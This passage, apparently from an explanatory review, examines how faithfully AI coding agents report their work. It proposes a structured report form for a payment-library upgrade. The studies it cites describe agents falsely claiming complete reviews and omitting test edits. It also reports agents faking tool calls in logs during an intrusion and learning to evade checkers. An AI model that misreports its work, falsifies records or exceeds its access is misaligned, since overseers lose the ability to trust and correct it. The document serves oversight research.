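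In those 774 runs, agents falsely claimed a complete review 52.8% of the time, left the gap unmentioned 27.5% of the time, and admitted it only 19.6% of the time, although the prompt had asked about scope. Agents that made the false claim missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers chose large, scattered sets of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates shouldn't be read as typical of everyday work.

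Agents' admissions of incomplete or failed work seem more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build or improve other agents, compared the builders' final reports with records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 cases, the true rate of false admissions could still be as high as about 13%. In one false report, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a program whose final file differed from every version it had run. A report of a passed test should therefore identify the version tested.

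Yang and colleagues built a program that compares each claim in a report with the records, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a list of common kinds of false claim. In a test on 2,356 claims, it caught 87.0% of the unfaithful ones, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 59.7% when the researchers simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. Giving the checker a list of faults evidently helped, although the researchers warn that the labels they used to score the program may contain some of the same errors it makes.

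A claim checker can't find omissions, because an agent that never mentions the edited test makes no claim to check. Finding omitted deviations requires starting from the baseline and the trace, then checking whether the report mentions each departure. Agents rarely volunteer this information. Of the 20,641 claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted from final messages, only 5.3% were about something the agent had not done.

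The trace has limits as well. A model that read everything that appeared on the terminal could answer 73.6% of Xu and colleagues' questions, more than it could from the reports, but the terminal record was almost four times as long. An agent may also falsify a record that it can write to. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators found clear evidence of fake tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The log should therefore be kept by software that the agent can't access.

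### Questions, second readers and named owners

An agent's session may close before the developer has read the report and thought of a question. Saving the session could partly solve this problem by letting her question it days later. Xu and colleagues got their accurate answers by questioning copies of the agents' sessions, which they had made at four points in the work.

An automatic read-back could supply that reason. Before the session closes, a second model would read only the report and write out what it inferred about the work. From "Upgraded the payment library and updated its configuration", it might infer that the tests were unchanged and every check had run. The agent could then correct these inferences, or a program could check them against the log. The program would be safer, because the agent might accept the same gap it left in its report.

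The second reader could also miss the same errors as the first. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5 to decide whether session logs supported agents' claims. It accepted 67% of a sample of 99 claims, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. Anthropic's Claude Code produced 82.9% of the sessions in the collection, so the judge and the agent usually came from the same model family.

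Yang and colleagues' more accurate checker used an OpenAI model on sessions from the same collection. Its higher accuracy fits the idea of a shared blind spot, but the OpenAI model was also much newer and had better instructions. Rocchia lists using a reviewer from a different model family as an untested idea.

Adding more agents doesn't make the report honest either. When Smyth and colleagues required six models to delegate parts of the review to other agents, more runs covered every file. But 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model, didn't disclose that they were incomplete.

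For open items, the evidence favours a clear order to stop over the owner's name. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, the next agent recognised the unmet condition in 92.2% of runs when the restored note lacked only the owner, but in 40.6% when it lacked only the stop label. The tests ended when the next agent chose an action, so they didn't measure whether anyone obtained the missing approval, which is where a name should help. It has to be a person's name, since an agent can't settle anything after its session has closed.

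### Rewarding candour

Training, rather than fear of blame, may discourage an agent from reporting candidly. Smyth and colleagues suggest that if graders see only a persuasive final message, a report that admits partial work may score below one that claims completion. They didn't test this, but they note that OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders rewarding attempts that looked successful.

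OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in Smyth and colleagues' tests. This suggests that honesty about impossible tasks may not carry over to tedious ones. It doesn't show that the training failed, because there is no comparison with the same models trained without it.

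Rocchia describes work by Joglekar and colleagues on a closer counterpart to protected reporting, called a confession. After its main answer, the model writes a separate account of its behavior, and training rewards that account for honesty regardless of the main answer's score. An agent could then admit that it had edited a test without losing reward. In Rocchia's own setup, by contrast, the model wrote its record together with the answer and received no separate reward for honesty.

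Rewarding an agent merely for avoiding false claims can also make it uselessly cautious, since it can earn the credit by writing almost nothing. Yang and colleagues propose testing for this by scoring three reports of the same work, one overstated, one faithful and one so hedged that it denies real progress. All three should get the same credit for the task but different scores for reporting. They also warn that an agent trained against an imperfect checker may learn to evade it.

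### The payment report, written twice

Suppose the agent that upgraded the payment library sends this message:

> I've upgraded the payment library to version 5 and updated the configuration to match. The refund test now reflects how the new version reports refunds, and the tests pass. The upgrade is ready for release.

The diff would confirm the first sentence, and the log would confirm that the tests the agent ran had passed. A reviewer who checked each claim separately might object only to "ready for release". But the developer would not learn about any of the three deviations from the message.

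The same work could produce this report instead:

| Field | Agent's entry | What could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Do not release yet. Three items need a decision. | The saved instruction, together with the entries below |
| Done | Upgraded the payment library from version 4 to version 5. | Diff |
| Changed against instructions | Edited the refund test. It required "refunded" and now requires "pending". You had ruled out changes to the tests. | Diff for the edit, saved instruction for the ban |
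| Reason | Version 5 reports a refund as pending until the bank confirms it. | Neither; the library's manual or a trial refund |
| Not done | The slow check. No trial payment has gone through version 5. | Log, which contains no such command |
| Assumed | A 30-second wait for the bank's reply, in payments.conf. Found no source for this figure. | Diff for the number; the log can show that the figure was in nothing the agent read |
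| Added beyond the request | None | Diff |
| Checks run | Every test except the slow check, after the last edit. All passed. | Log |
| To settle before release | Keep or undo the test edit: you. Decide whether to run the slow check: you. Confirm the time limit: you, with the bank. | Neither |

The status comes first so that a reader who stops there still knows not to release the software. Each open item is written as a decision with a name beside it, because the Chicago interns conveyed tasks more successfully than facts.

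An agent could fill in this form falsely, but software could catch some of the false entries. If the agent wrote "None" under "Changed against instructions", a program could check the diff for edits to test files that the saved instruction prohibits. If it wrote "None" under "Not done", the program could compare the required checks with the log. A false "None" under "Assumed" is much harder to catch. A program could flag any number the agent introduced that wasn't in anything it read, but it would also flag many harmless choices.

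### When thousands of reports reach one reader

A developer can read one such form in a minute or two, but someone who supervises many agents can't read thousands. Automated checking reduces this work but doesn't eliminate it. If 1,000 reports resembled those in Yang and colleagues' test, their checker would raise about 1,130 alarms, about 100 of them false, and miss about 150 unfaithful claims.

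Following up an alarm also takes time. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with a claim that a user had challenged took 4.3 more messages from the user on average and 12.7 minutes of the agent's recorded time.

These precedents support checking a report more or less thoroughly depending on the decision that relies on it. One agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10, but the four task files it had created were still usable. Another reported that a fix was in a pull request that had merged more than an hour before the fix existed, so anyone who relied on the report would have released software without the fix. A supervisor with limited time should prioritize reports like the second agent's, and any report of finished work that is about to reach customers.
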